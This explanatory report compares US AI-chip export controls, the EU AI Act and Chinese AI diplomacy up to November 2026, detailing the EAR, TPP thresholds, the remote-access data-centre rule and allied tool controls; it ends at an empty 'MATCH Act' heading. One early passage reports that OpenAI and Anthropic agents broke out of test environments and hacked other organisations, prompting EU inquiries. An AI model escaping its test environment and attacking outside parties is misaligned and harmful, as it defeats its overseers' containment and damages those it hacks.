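# US chip export controls, EU AI regulation and Chinese AI diplomacy compared

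## What are the three approaches, and what power does each rest on?

The United States, the European Union and China each try to shape how other countries build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The US government decides who may buy the most powerful AI chips. The EU writes rules for any company that offers AI to Europeans, and China offers other governments agreements, training and membership of new institutions. These approaches developed over about four years, starting in October 2022.

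All three approaches were visible in one week of November 2026. On Sunday 15 November, ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration, a promise to protect the supply chains behind AI, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They signed it at a retreat of Pax Silica, the US-led group that coordinates on those supply chains. On Monday, the US government issued a rule to curb Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres in third countries. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that companies in five countries now needed US licences for the most advanced chips. One of the five was Singapore, which had signed the declaration the day before.

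The European Commission questioned two American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. It sent its requests for information in October and was still assessing the replies in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

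### Legal vocabulary

These events differ legally. The Monday rule is an export control, which forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces such controls. The rule is also extraterritorial, meaning that it binds people or acts outside the United States. For example, a transfer of chips between two firms in Malaysia can need the US government's permission.

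The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems and models offered or used in the EU, also applies to foreigners, but on a different basis. A developer in California is subject to it if it offers a model in the EU.

In a binding agreement between states, usually a treaty, each state accepts a legal duty, and a breach violates international law even where no court can hear the case. In a non-binding agreement, states declare what they intend to do, and a state that goes back on its word faces political rather than legal consequences. The San Francisco Declaration looks non-binding because its signatories affirmed a shared endeavour and proposed five working groups.

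After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a bilateral agreement, meaning one between two states. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for human control of AI in general but does not mention a military pledge. Such differences are a common problem with non-binding understandings, because the parties don't have to describe them the same way.

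### The chip supply chain

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplication, and an AI chip is a processor that performs very many multiplications at once. No country makes these chips alone. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes a highly distributed and specialised supply chain that starts with raw materials from countries as far apart as China, Chile and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

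The next step is design. Nvidia, in California, designs the processors that most developers outside China use to train their models, but it owns no factory that could make them. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, most of it from two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence.

Lithography prints the design onto a disc of silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells machines that use it. Each machine costs well over $100 million and contains mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and an American light source, which an ASML subsidiary develops in San Diego.

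Lithography is one stage of fabrication, the months-long process in which a factory repeatedly prints, etches and coats the silicon. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates most of the world's advanced processors, including Nvidia's. Its nearest rivals are Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Much of the non-lithography machinery in these factories comes from three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and from Tokyo Electron of Japan.

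AI chips need high-bandwidth memory because a fast processor sits idle if its data arrives slowly. This memory consists of chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. Packaging, where TSMC also leads, then joins the processor and memory on a single base.

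The finished chips go into data centres, where tens of thousands of them may work on one model. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run the largest businesses that rent out computing power. A control on goods starts to become less effective at this last step, because customers can use chips without possessing them. For example, a company in Beijing can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over a network, which is called remote access.

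A few narrow points in this chain matter so much because making a chip requires every step. A country with superb designers and cheap electricity still cannot make up for a lack of advanced lithography machines. It has to use older methods, which cost more and produce more faulty chips. A state that governs one step can therefore hold up the whole product, even if that step accounts for little of the final price, provided that suppliers are few and a replacement takes longer than the buyer can wait. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, for example, took roughly two decades to go from research to mass production. Wheat gives no such leverage, because a buyer refused by one seller can go to another.

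The United States shares this leverage with other countries. American firms dominate chip design, design software and much of the machinery, but the two tightest bottlenecks are in the Netherlands and Taiwan. China has a strong position in refining gallium and rare earths. To block exports of Dutch machines or Taiwanese chips, the US government needs either an ally's consent or a rule that covers foreign factories using American technology.

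### Three sources of power

The American approach rests on control of a scarce input. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how this kind of power works in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that economic networks grow unevenly. Newcomers gain most by joining the largest hub, which makes it larger still, until most traffic runs through a handful of places. Many people had instead expected trade to tie states together so closely that none could bully the others without hurting itself.

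A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they called the chokepoint effect. One of their main cases was SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between banks, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012. They added that the state also needs institutions at home that are able to use the hub. The United States has such an institution in BIS. Licensing also gives it a little of the panopticon effect, since applicants have to disclose who is buying the chips and where they will go.

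The theory fits chips less well than payments, because chips can be smuggled and stockpiled. Using a chokepoint also gives the other side a reason to do without the hub. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the best China could buy under licence, and that China was ordering few of them because it was building up its own chip industry. He also thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying that China is behind, but his explanation for the few orders is more credible because it counts against the policy.

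The EU's power rests on access to its market of some 450 million fairly prosperous consumers. The EU has no chip company comparable to Nvidia, and the Dutch government, rather than the EU, licenses ASML's exports. But companies that want to sell in the EU must follow its rules, and under the AI Act the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. These rules may also spread well beyond Europe, a process called the Brussels effect.

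The EU's power depends on how much a company wants to sell in Europe. It is stronger over products than over laboratory work, because the AI Act exempts research. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubted whether the Act covered the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, since both happened during testing.

China's diplomacy rests on a third source of power, the recognition, finance and technology it can offer its partners. Recognition may mean a founding seat in a new body such as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states set up in Shanghai in July 2026. Finance and technology may mean loans, equipment, training for officials, or AI models that anyone can download and run. Governments take part voluntarily and face no fine if they later lose interest. This makes the offer easy to accept, particularly for governments with little hope of a place in Pax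 Silica or a say in EU law. It also makes it hard to know how much influence China gets in return.

In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", sorted the three powers differently, by what each believes the state should do about technology at home. In her account, the American model is market-driven, based on trust in companies, free speech and a limited role for government. China's is state-driven and uses technology to promote growth, control society and keep Communist Party rule stable. The European model is rights-driven, with the state protecting individuals and democracy against both companies and governments. She argued that the United States exports its model through its technology companies, China through the infrastructure it builds abroad, and the EU through regulation.

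Farrell and Newman are the better guide to a government's means and Bradford to its motives, and the two may not match. Trump's remarks at Shenzhen fit a market-driven model, but three days earlier his administration had told data centres around the world which customers they could serve with American chips. A government can leave AI makers alone while policing who buys chips, and "market-driven" describes only the first of these policies.

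### What each power says it wants

The US government says it wants to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. It is also committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

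The second aim was military from the start. When BIS announced the first broad chip controls in October 2022, it argued that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. The San Francisco Declaration likewise covers technologies that could give hostile actors "significant military or intelligence advantages".

Others see a broader purpose. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can obtain for both military and civilian AI, as part of an economic as well as a military struggle. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily goes further in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accusing the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle"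 in the name of security.

The military purpose is probably sincere, but it cannot be separated from the commercial one, because the same chips can train a customer-service model or one that plans an air campaign, and a limit on computing power restricts both. Yet the licensed sale of H200s to China is hard to reconcile with a purely military aim, and suggests that the administration is weighing security against revenue or bargaining room.

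The first article of the AI Act sets out the EU's aims, which are to improve the working of the single market, promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the central concern of the American controls. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, put the aim more bluntly in October 2026. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," she said, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes Euronews.

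Xi used almost the same words at Shenzhen, where he urged China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". But he meant cooperation between governments, whereas Virkkunen meant the legal duties of companies. China's other stated aim is equal access. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, China declared that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. This principle appeals to countries that cannot get chips, and it is useful to China because China is under chip controls itself.

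These labels are simplifications. The United States uses diplomacy as well as export licensing. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed its Pax Silica declaration, which favours pro-growth AI policy over strict regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, some observers see Pax Silica itself as a chokepoint, a "club" whose members could enforce control over the chip supply chain. China requires export licences for gallium and rare earths, and it imposes binding rules on companies that offer generative AI to its public. EU member states license exports too. The three differ in which tool they use first and which they have the means to use well.

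### Timeline, 2022–2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS issues its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China.
- **18 October 2023:** Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
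- **12 December 2025:** The United States and six partners launch Pax Silica, according to the Hudson Institute (2026); the Elcano Royal Institute dates the signing to 11 December.
- **July 2026:** Twenty-nine states found WAICO in Shanghai.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's AI Office gains its enforcement powers under the AI Act.
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
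- **15 November 2026:** Ten states sign the San Francisco Declaration.
- **19 November 2026:** The new US chip rule takes effect on the day that Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

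## How does a US chip rule bind companies outside the United States?

American export control law binds people through the items they handle, so it can cover a sale between two Malaysian firms with no American owners, staff or offices. BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether the EAR require a licence depends on what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. But the item must first be "subject to the EAR", which is not straightforward to establish for a chip made in Taiwan.

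### How a foreign-made chip comes under US law

Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is everything of US origin anywhere in the world, however often it has changed hands. The EAR can therefore also require a licence for a re-export (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or an in-country transfer (a change of end user or end use within one foreign country).

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if more than a set share of its value comes from American content that would itself need a licence for the destination. The share is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. A Korean machine worth $1 million and bound for China is therefore subject to the EAR if it contains more than $250,000 of such content. For some sensitive items BIS sets the share at zero, so a single controlled part is enough.

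BIS can regulate an AI chip made in Taiwan even if the chip contains no American parts. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, under which a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. Almost any advanced chip meets at least one of these conditions, because nearly all advanced factories use American machines and nearly all chip designers use American software.

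The rule dates from 1959 but mattered little until 2020, when BIS rewrote it to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. BIS writes separate versions for particular products and destinations so that the rule doesn't cover every phone and washing machine. The version for advanced computing, section 734.9(h), applies only to items that also match an official description of a powerful chip or computer.

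Those descriptions are in the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of item a code. Entry 3A090 covers powerful chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. BIS sorts countries into groups to set out which destinations require a licence. Country Group D:5, which matters most for AI, contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China but name Macau separately.

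BIS can also single out a company by putting it on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send it items that others in its country could buy without one. A "footnote 4" mark adds a special foreign direct product rule for that company. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, with this mark. Any foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) then needed a US licence to send them chips.

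A listed company can try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS therefore extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended this change six weeks later. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal.

End-use controls depend on the seller's state of mind. The seller needs a licence when it has "knowledge" that the buyer will put the item to a restricted use, such as building a missile. The EAR define knowledge to include "awareness of a high probability", and BIS can infer that awareness from wilful blindness. If a distributor's new customer has no website, orders 2,000 processors and wants them sent to a freight forwarder, the distributor can't defend itself by saying that it never asked what the processors were for.

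The Nvidia H100, the processor behind many of the AI models of 2023 and 2024, shows how these rules work together. Nvidia designed it with American software and TSMC makes it in Taiwan on American machines, so it is a foreign direct product. Its speed puts it in entry 3A090. A Taiwanese assembler builds eight H100s into a server, which falls under 4A090, and sells the server to a Malaysian company. If that company resells it to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group, the sale is an in-country transfer to a firm with a parent in Country Group D:5. The company therefore needs a US licence, even if the chips have never been in the United States.

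BIS relies mainly on the threat of penalties to make foreign firms comply, because it has no police in a country such as Malaysia and its inspectors can visit a warehouse there only if the Malaysian government agrees. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can cut a company off from American supplies. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei. A company that needed no American technology could ignore most of these penalties, but hardly any advanced chip companies outside China are in that position.

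### How the rules measure a chip

BIS cannot list every AI chip by name, since designers would simply rename them. Its main measure since 2023 is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. It is multiplied by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually count operations this way too, so their published speed can replace 2 × MacTOPS in the formula. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

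The H100's main server version performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is practically the same. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a designer can't get under a limit by quoting the speed for longer numbers. Nvidia also advertises speeds about twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but TPP excludes those speeds.

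If BIS limited only TPP, a designer could divide a big processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and join them in the package. BIS therefore also limits performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Cutting a chip into quarters divides its TPP by four but leaves its density unchanged. To lower the density, a manufacturer has to use more silicon for the same amount of computing, which costs more.

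Entry 3A090.a covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Entry 3A090.b covers weaker chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 |
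| Silicon area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Control list entry | 3A090.a | neither |

The H100 is more than three times over the main limit. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules appeared, with specifications just below their limits. Its TPP is 32 points short of the 2,400 test. It exceeds the 1,600 test, but that test only covers chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. Nvidia kept both figures low by using silicon the same size as the H100's with about 85% of the computing power removed.

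TPP also takes no account of memory. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4 terabytes a second, somewhat more than the H100's, and memory speed often limits a chip when it is running a finished model rather than training one. The H20 was therefore a better chip than its TPP suggests. Washington later required a licence for it anyway. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to case-by-case review of some sales to China in January 2026, it capped both memory bandwidth (at 6,500 gigabytes a second) and TPP (at 21,000), which made Nvidia's H200 eligible for that review.

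### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rules used a cruder test. A chip needed a licence for China if it had both a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800. The H800 could calculate as fast as an H100. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added performance density.

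The 2023 rules also added a condition based on where a buyer is headquartered, which turned out to matter more abroad. From November of that year, suppliers needed a license to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). A Chinese firm could therefore no longer avoid the controls by taking delivery in Singapore.

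In December 2024 BIS turned to the earlier stages of production. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put high-bandwidth memory under control, along with more chipmaking tools, and created new foreign direct product rules for tools made abroad. (Some allies with controls of their own got exemptions.)

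All these rules targeted only China and a few dozen other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 instead required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The requirement also covered the weights (the trained parameters) of models that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, unless the developer had published them.

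The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy almost without limit. States under arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most other countries were in the middle tier and faced quotas, generally about 790 million TPP per country up to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The rule divided the EU's single market by placing several members, including Poland and Portugal, in this middle tier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented the rule as a way to ease sales to safe destinations, which was partly true for the top tier, but governments in the middle tier saw it as a limit on their industries.

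The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. But it did not repeal the rule, and exporters spent the next year unsure which of the older requirements it contained still applied. Some asked about the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it was still in force. The agency added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

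BIS formally repealed the earlier rule only in November 2026, and only in part. The new rule removed the quotas and the control on model weights but, as Morrison Foerster points out, kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. That scope makes a Taiwanese-made chip subject to American law in any country, and the new rule depends on it.

### The rule of November 2026

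Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them. In 2009 BIS had issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, because the customer receives no item, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows this position without overturning it. BIS still does not treat renting out a computer as an export. Instead, it controls the delivery of the chip based on how the data centre will use it.

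The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a new end-use control, section 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Chips that stay in the country are not exported, so the rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents computing time from a data centre in Virginia.

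"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. That is about 760 H100s (15,824 TPP each), or 95 standard eight-chip servers. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is around 330 chips. The leading laboratories train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the limit is far below what a competitor at the frontier would want, but it still allows useful work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its 2024 V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 760 of those chips could complete in about five months.

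The threshold also applies to linked data centres, to stop an operator from staying under the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition should work well against training, which needs thousands of chips in constant contact. It may work less well against running finished models, because a customer can send separate requests to several unconnected operators, none of which sees the total.

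The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. There is no *de minimis* share, so building a controlled American chip into a foreign machine does not exempt the chip. Sellers and operators have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. BIS will decide on applications case by case, which is more lenient than a presumption of refusal.

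Commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, are exempt. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the exempt computing must serve no other purpose and that reporting requirements apply. The exemption covers a large and ordinary use of rented chips by Chinese internet companies. It will be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models.

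Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is an odd penalty for breaking a law, probably because BIS has no transaction to license. An operator who bought chips lawfully in 2024 and still rents them to the same customer is not exporting or transferring anything. BIS can, however, stop the operator from getting more chips. The agency calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Morrison Foerster finds some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", and operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to contest them.

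Under a separate requirement, advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement depends on the destination alone, so the 12,000,000 threshold does not apply. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

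Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The security argument for this difference is that BIS can punish an American parent at home if chips go missing. The exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage, which fits the administration's wish to see the world run on American technology. American operators abroad are still subject to the separate control on computing for Chinese customers.

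The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tightened its rules for foundries and chip packagers. A foundry sees a design but may not know who the real customer is, and in 2024 investigators found TSMC silicon inside a Huawei processor. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip was a 3A090.a data-centre chip unless there was evidence to the contrary, such as a trusted packager's confirmation that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country for which AI chips need a licence.

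Commerce used its powers under the 2018 act to put the rule into effect without the usual public consultation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still change the threshold or the way it counts linked sites. In its announcement, BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That suggests the White House and the Treasury, which also handle trade talks with China, will have a large say in how strictly BIS applies it.

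### The objection under international law

International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do anywhere. It also lets a state act against some foreign conduct that threatens its security or has substantial effects at home, though governments disagree about how far this power extends. A Malaysian company that rents computers in Malaysia to a Chinese customer is neither American nor in the United States, so the US claim to jurisdiction has to be based on the chip. Critics object that a chip has no nationality on which to base such a claim.

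European governments objected to the reach of US export controls in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The European Community protested that "goods and technology do not have any nationality" and that no known rule of international law gave a state jurisdiction over people because they held its goods or technology. That September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American group, to deliver seismic instruments that it had withheld because of the embargo. The court found that neither nationality, security nor effects within the United States justified the American order. Reagan lifted the ban in November.

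American officials and lawyers have offered several replies. One is that the companies consented, because buyers of American technology usually sign contracts promising to obey US export rules. This argument is persuasive for TSMC, which knew the terms when it chose its American machines. It is much weaker for someone who bought a used server from a local dealer, and the November rule expressly covers owners who had no part in the original sale.

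The United States can also defend the rule on security grounds. BIS argues that rented chips can train models for designing weapons of mass destruction or for cyber-espionage, and a state need not wait for the harm to occur. Lawyers traditionally used this ground for a narrow set of acts, such as counterfeiting a state's currency or spying on it. Renting out a general-purpose computer threatens a state much less directly, because any harm depends on what somebody else later does with it. The recommender exemption helps the American case somewhat because it shows an attempt to limit the rule to dangerous uses. But a threshold of 760 H100s also covers a great deal of harmless work.

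The best American reply is that no state has to sell. If the United States may refuse to supply a Malaysian data centre at all, it may presumably supply it on conditions and stop when the operator breaks them. Refusing a sale is an act on American territory. This argument justifies cutting off a foreign company much better than it justifies fining or jailing its managers. It is also harder to apply to the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington also forbids sales by others. For example, BIS can stop a Taiwanese factory from selling its own goods to a Chinese customer.

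No court is likely to settle the matter. China challenged the first chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security questions. Foreign companies rarely challenge the rules in court either, because winning would not restore their supplies. In November 2026 BIS extended its warnings from companies to governments that tolerate evasion. It said they could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system, all of which Washington can impose without claiming jurisdiction over anyone abroad.

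## How does Washington get allies to match its controls?

In October 2022 BIS stopped American companies from selling many advanced chipmaking tools to China, but companies in other countries could still sell theirs. A Chinese factory that lost its Californian supplier of etching machines could try to buy them from Tokyo Electron instead. Trade officials use the term backfilling for such sales, in which the American company loses the business and China still gets the machine.

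Sales figures don't show how much backfilling took place. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose above 40% in early 2024, but it rose to similar levels at Applied Materials and Lam Research. Chinese factories were buying huge numbers of tools for making older chips, which governments mostly left unrestricted. Backfilling was still a risk, because a factory can replace one supplier's etching machine with another's after some months of adjusting its process.

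No American company makes advanced lithography machines, so the US government could at first withhold only people and parts. The October 2022 rules barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories. Within days, the Dutch manufacturer ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its Dutch engineers could continue. The US therefore asked the Dutch government to restrict exports of the machines themselves.

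### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not help

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan already belonged to a forum for agreeing on export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was founded in 1996 and has 42 member states. Its members keep common lists of arms and of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). But they decide by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change to the lists. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been under Western chip controls and has relied heavily on Chinese suppliers, so it has had no reason to help tighten controls on China.

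Wassenaar was a weak tool even before 2022. Each member decides for itself whether to license a listed item, and none can veto another's sale. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, was directed at a common enemy, the Soviet bloc, and gave members a veto over one another's exports there. Wassenaar's founders agreed not to direct it against any state.

The lithography entry on the dual-use list, for example, covers machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, so the Dutch government already had the legal means to keep them from China, which it has done since 2019. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so the entry does not cover them. The best of these are immersion machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns.

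A second test covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, according to this formula:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and is 1.35 for a good immersion machine. K is a constant that represents the skill of the printing process. Wassenaar set it at 0.35, which gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, so the machine is not controlled. Later American and Dutch rules set K at 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres, so the same machine is controlled. Changing K at Wassenaar would have required Russia's consent.

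### The understanding of January 2023

The Biden administration therefore negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, the two governments that mattered most. On 27 January 2023, officials from the three countries met in Washington and reached an understanding that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of some of their own chipmaking tools. The governments published no text and barely acknowledged the agreement. Secrecy let each ally present its rules as a national decision, which made them easier to defend at home and in Beijing, but it also left no shared definition of what counted as matching the US controls.

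Japan announced its rules on 31 March and brought them into force on 23 July 2023. They added 23 types of equipment to the national control list: eleven for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exporters could use simplified licences for 42 friendly countries and regions, but needed individual approval for China. The rules did not name China, and the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied that they were aimed at any particular country.

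The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September 2023. EU law lets a member state control unlisted dual-use goods on grounds of public security, so the Netherlands could act without waiting for the other members. The rules required ASML to get a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i immersion machine and later models. They applied to machines with an overlay error, the error in placing one layer of a chip on top of another, of 1.5 nanometres or less. The slightly older NXT:1980i was exempt because its overlay error was about 1.6 nanometres.

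Chinese customers stocked up on machines between the announcement of the Dutch restrictions and the date they took effect. The Dutch government had told parliament of its plans in March, and ASML could deliver the newest machines under existing licences until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024. Some of the increase came from old orders that ASML had been too busy to fill, but stockpiling surely contributed.

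### Exemptions for allies with matching rules

The US wanted a stricter limit than the Dutch one. In October 2023 BIS published a rule that reduced the *de minimis* share to zero for immersion machines with an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to factories in China that made advanced chips. A single controlled American part was now enough to bring an NXT:1980i under American law. But the rule did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list.

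This let the Dutch government either license exports of the machine or leave the decision to BIS. On 7 September 2024 it extended its licensing requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML now applied to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences. The company called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

BIS used the same method on a larger scale that December, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made tools. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel or Malaysia. An exempt government keeps the right to decide on its companies' exports, but BIS can withdraw the exemption if that government's rules fall behind the American ones.

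### The MATCH Act

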